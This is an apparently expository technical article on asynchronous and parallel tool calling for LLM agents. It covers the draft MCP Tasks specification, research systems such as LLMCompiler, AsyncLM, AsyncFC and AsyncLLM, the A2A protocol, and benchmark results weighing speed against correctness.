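A synchronous interface needs only a request and a result. When a call can outlast a turn, the harness also has to identify the call, track its status, and decide when to tell the model about it. *Tasks*, a draft Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification from June 2026, shows how this works for tools connected through MCP.

| Need | How MCP tasks meet it |
|---|---|
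| Identifier | The server creates a task ID |
| Status | Working, input required, completed, failed or canceled |
| Delivery of the result | The harness asks for it at a suggested interval, or subscribes to notifications if the server offers them |
| Cancellation | The harness can request it, but the server doesn't have to stop the work |
| Expiry | The task has a lifetime, counted from its creation, after which the server may delete it |
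| Entry into the model's context | The harness decides |

The server must store a task before returning its ID, so that a status query will find it. The draft also advises harnesses to save the ID permanently and resume after a crash. But if the reply containing the ID is lost, the harness can't look the task up, because the protocol no longer has a method for listing tasks. It then has to use an idempotency key or check the service, as it would after any other timeout.

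The statuses are easy to misread. A call can be marked "completed" even if the tool returned an error, so the harness has to read the result before it tells the model that an update succeeded. The work behind a "failed" task could still be running, because the server may mark a task as failed at any time after its lifetime ends.

### The service update as a task

Suppose a tool updates the web service and finishes when version 2 is live. The server returns a suggested interval of 10 seconds between status checks and a task lifetime of five minutes. The model writes release notes while the update runs.

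| Second | Exchange between harness and server | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness sends the call and indicates that it supports tasks. The server returns a task ID and the status "working". | A note that the update is running |
| 10, 20, 30 | The harness asks for the status, and the server returns "working". | Nothing |
| 40 | The server returns "completed" with the tool's result. | Nothing, because the model is in the middle of a response |
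| 48 | None | The result, which the harness adds when the response ends |

Message formats require a tool result directly after a call, so the note at second 0 takes its place. The real result comes later as a separate message.

If a colleague orders a rollback to version 1 at second 45, the result is already stale when the model reads it at second 48. The task's record includes the time of its last update, so the harness could pass the result's age to the model. But the task describes only the original call, so the harness can't use it to detect the colleague's change.

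Canceling the update at second 20 would also leave its outcome uncertain. The server only has to acknowledge the cancellation request, and the task can still end as "completed". The draft allows the harness to stop checking after it cancels, but if the action changes something, the harness should keep checking until it knows what happened.

### Parallel calls, background calls and interruptible inference

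Parallel calls start together, and the agent waits for all of them to finish. With background calls, the agent keeps working while the calls run. Interruptible inference lets the model receive new information while it is generating a response.

Parallel and background calls both save time. Suppose an agent has to run a 30-second test suite and a 40-second service update that don't depend on each other, and the model needs 20 seconds to write its responses. The total is 90 seconds if everything happens one step at a time. If the two calls run in parallel, it drops to 60 seconds. If the model can also write all its responses during the calls, it drops to 40 seconds.

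Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, give the largest possible speedup as

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{LLM}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{\max(T_{\text{LLM}},\, T_{\text{cp}})},$$

where $T_{\text{LLM}}$ is the model's generation time, $T_{\text{tool}}$ is the sum of all the calls' durations, and $T_{\text{cp}}$ is the duration of the longest chain of calls that must run in sequence. In the example, $R = 90/40 = 2.25$. If the update had to wait for the tests, $T_{\text{cp}}$ would be 70 seconds and $R$ only about 1.3. Real agents fall short of this limit, because the model usually has to read at least one result before it can write its final response.

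Interruptible inference can let the model react sooner. In the service update, the model could read the result at second 40 instead of second 48. It could also learn of the colleague's change while writing the announcement, if something reports that change.

### From plans to interrupts

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMCompiler, an early system for parallel calls. In the paper's example, a user asks how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's. A model called the planner writes two searches and a calculation, using the placeholders \$1 and \$2 in the calculation for the search results. A second component replaces the placeholders with the results and sends each call, as soon as its inputs are ready, to a third component that runs it. The planner can write a new plan if the results require one.

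LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct, which makes one call at a time. It was also up to 6.7 times cheaper and up to about 9% more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to less interference from intermediate results. ReAct agents sometimes repeated a call or stopped after seeing only part of the evidence.

Two papers from 2024 describe agents that can continue during a tool call. In *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2024) designed a voice assistant that could discuss the weather while preparing a travel itinerary. The harness adds one message when it sends a request and another, with the same ID, when the result arrives. It also adds a message every five seconds to show that time has passed.

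Each event's priority determines when it enters the context. By default, a tool result can interrupt the model while it is generating, but has to wait while the assistant is speaking. A user's message can interrupt both. There is little evidence that this works, since Ginart and colleagues report only sample recordings and their impression that further training helped the models write valid messages. They also found that models without such training could become confused when messages arrived out of order.

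Gim, Lee and Zhong (2024), in *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling*, present AsyncLM, which inserts the results of calls into the model's text as interrupts while the model is generating. AsyncLM holds interrupts back while the model is writing a call, so they don't split it. The model can write a marker to pause when it has nothing left to do. AsyncLM was up to 5.4 times faster than making calls in sequence, but the speed tests put the correct answers in the prompt, so they measured the schedule, not the model's ability to find it. In separate accuracy tests, GPT-4o did about as well as with ordinary calls, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse.

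*Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) extends this method to updates from the user and the environment. The agent can start a call before the user has finished giving instructions, but holds sensitive calls until they are confirmed.

### Placeholders that the model can use

Running tools in the background doesn't by itself change how the model deals with missing information. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) separates the problem of when the outside work runs from the problem of how the model represents what it is still waiting for.

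Feng and colleagues address the second problem with futures, a long-established programming device in which a label stands for a value not yet known. Their system, AsyncFC, returns a future immediately after each call. The model can use that future as an input to the next call, which AsyncFC runs once the value is available. AsyncFC adds finished results to the context between the model's responses, and the model can also wait for a particular result.

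AsyncFC's futures could prevent the error in AsyncTool where an agent invented a stock symbol because the real one hadn't arrived. The agent could request the price of "the symbol from call 1" without knowing the symbol. A future doesn't help if the model has to read the value to decide what to do, such as whether to buy a share at the current price.

AsyncFC runs tools one at a time by default, in the order the model called them, while the model continues to write. Developers can label what each tool reads and changes, and calls that don't conflict then run in parallel. If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels the calls that depend on it and tells the model which call failed and which ones it canceled.

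Feng and colleagues tested this on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5.6 Sol. Parallel calls alone made the agent 1.04 times faster, and AsyncFC made it 1.40 times faster. The agent solved 79.0% of the tasks with the original harness, 79.0% with parallel calls and 79.3% with AsyncFC.

### AsyncLLM: several routines with a shared memory

In September 2026, *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* introduced AsyncLLM, in which several copies of one model work at the same time and see each other's unfinished text. Each copy runs as a coroutine, a routine that can pause and resume while others run. One might reason about a problem while another summarizes the reasoning for the user.

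Every coroutine writes to its own block of memory and has a view, an ordered list of the blocks it can read. The summarizer's view contains the user's request, the reasoning so far and its own summary. The reasoner's view omits the summary because the reasoner doesn't need it. The blocks hold the internal data the model computed when it first processed the text, so a coroutine can use another's work without processing it again.

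The difficulty is that this data normally depends on everything earlier in the text, while different views may put the blocks in a different order. In some layers of the models tested, each token $t$ updates a running state $S$ by

$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + B_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are matrices computed for that token. Repeated updates of this form combine into a single one, so AsyncLLM can store a whole block as one pair of matrices, $P$ and $Q$. If the state is $S_0$ at the start and a view puts block 1 before block 2, the state after both blocks is

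$$(S_0P_1 + Q_1)P_2 + Q_2.$$

For a view that reverses the blocks, the program applies the same pairs in reverse order. The amount of computation depends on the number of blocks, not the number of tokens. In other layers, which store separate data for each token, the program adjusts only the new token's position relative to each block.

If two coroutines read each other's blocks while writing, the combined memory doesn't match any text the model could have read from start to finish. Only experiments can show whether the model still understands it.

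### What the AsyncLLM experiments found

The experiments used Qwen models without further training. In one experiment, the model had to notice new events in soccer videos. Qwen3.5-9B got 62.8% of events right, compared with 52.8% for Mage-VL, a model trained for live video, and 54.9% for a larger Qwen model. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, AsyncLLM reacted much faster than an agent that reasoned before each move, and kept the benefits of reasoning.

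The test closest to office and server work had 34 tasks in which the agent watched a computer's logs for problems such as memory leaks. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A forward pass is one run of the model and produces one token for each active coroutine.

| Agent | Correct answers | Forward passes | Share of the log seen before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers after reading the whole log | 21 of 34 | 8,452 | 100% |
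| Can answer early | 16 of 34 | 6,641 | 59% |
| Skips parts of the log | 9 of 34 | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 19 of 34 | 3,837 | 55% |

AsyncLLM answered after reading about half the log and got two fewer tasks right than the agent that read everything. The gap was the same with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B (14 compared with 16). With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

AsyncLLM mainly saves time rather than tokens. It averaged about two active coroutines, so its 3,837 passes would have produced roughly 7,900 tokens, almost as many as the slowest agent produced. Each coroutine also slows down as others join. On one GPU, this model generated 96 tokens per second with one coroutine and 438 with eight, or about 55 per coroutine.

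The results depended heavily on the prompt. Before the researchers told the model to consider only resource problems and to keep its reasoning short, it spent so long on unrelated issues that it fell behind the logs and scored below 10%.

The researchers also let models design their own coroutines from a description of the environment, but acknowledge that this isn't yet reliable. In Doom, these coroutines gave good initial results in the simpler task of collecting health packs but worse results in a corridor full of enemies. None of the experiments tested tool calls whose results arrive late, so it is unclear whether AsyncLLM would prevent the errors that agents made in AsyncTool.

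### Protocols and products in 2026

AsyncLLM needs direct access to the model's memory, which users of commercial models don't normally have. Protocols and products mostly handle long calls in the harness.

Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, describes how MCP's support for long-running tool calls developed. Tasks first appeared as an experimental feature in the November 25, 2025 version. The harness had to check for task support at several levels and requested a task itself. If the tool needed more information from the user, the harness had to open a connection that blocked until the user replied.

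Tasks became an official extension in the MCP version of July 28, 2026. The harness now declares support for them in each request, and the server decides whether to create one. Questions for the user arrive with an ordinary status check, and the harness can answer them later. Ordinary MCP calls remain synchronous, so both tools and harnesses need updating before a long call can become a task. MCP's C# library requires the July version or later for tasks, according to its guide, which is also called *Tasks*.

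Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a task in version 1.0 has an ID, a state, a history and the files or data it has produced. The client can follow a task through a live stream of updates. For long tasks, the 2025 specification also lets the agent send updates to a web address that the client provides, so the client needn't stay connected. Both ways of sending updates are optional in version 1.0, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the settings an agent uses to declare that it supports them. If a stream breaks, the client can subscribe to the task again. A task can also have several subscriptions at once, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*.

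Products differ in how soon they let the model continue while a call is running. Google's Gemini Live API, which is for voice assistants, runs calls in the background by default so that the user doesn't have to wait in silence, according to Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code first wait for a command to finish, and let the model continue only if the command runs past their time limits.

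Coding agents also accept some input while they work. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* cites OpenAI's "mid-turn steering", which lets users change a running request, and Anthropic's "by-the-way" questions. The companies haven't published exactly how steering works, so it is unclear whether the new input reaches the model during its reasoning or only before its next response.

### Speed and correctness

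Faster agents don't necessarily complete more tasks. Froger and colleagues tested parallel calls on Gaia2's Execution and Time tasks, and the calls barely changed success on the Time tasks.

| Model | One call at a time | Parallel calls | Change in average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 7.5% | +71 seconds |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 59.7% | −68 seconds |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9% | 34.9% | −64 seconds |
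| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7% | 51.7% | −435 seconds |

Froger and colleagues conclude that parallel calls improve efficiency but not success. This fits the results for Claude and GPT-5, whose scores changed by no more than chance could explain. But Llama became slower, and its success rate fell by almost half, a drop about three times its standard error. Gaia2's tools respond almost instantly, so the time saved came from writing fewer responses. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much time parallel calls would save with slow tools.

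AsyncFC's nearly identical scores on SWE-bench Lite are encouraging but don't rule out a small loss. If the runs were independent, the difference between two scores near 79% on 300 tasks would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. Using the same tasks for both runs probably makes the standard error somewhat smaller. The benchmark also gives each agent a private copy of a project, so no one else's work could make a result outdated.

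Working faster can help in a shared environment because others have less time to change it during the task. If a colleague changes the service once an hour on average, the chance of a change during a 14-minute task is about 21%. An agent that works 1.4 times faster finishes in 10 minutes, which reduces the chance to 15%. But when calls run in the background, a finished result can go unread until the model's next response, so it is older when the agent acts on it.

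Running actions at the same time can also put them in the wrong order. By default, AsyncFC would hold an announcement that version 2 is live until the update finished. If the developer had labeled the messaging tool as unrelated to the service, AsyncFC could send the announcement while the old version was still running. In AsyncLLM, a fast coroutine can similarly take a harmful action before a slower one has finished checking it.
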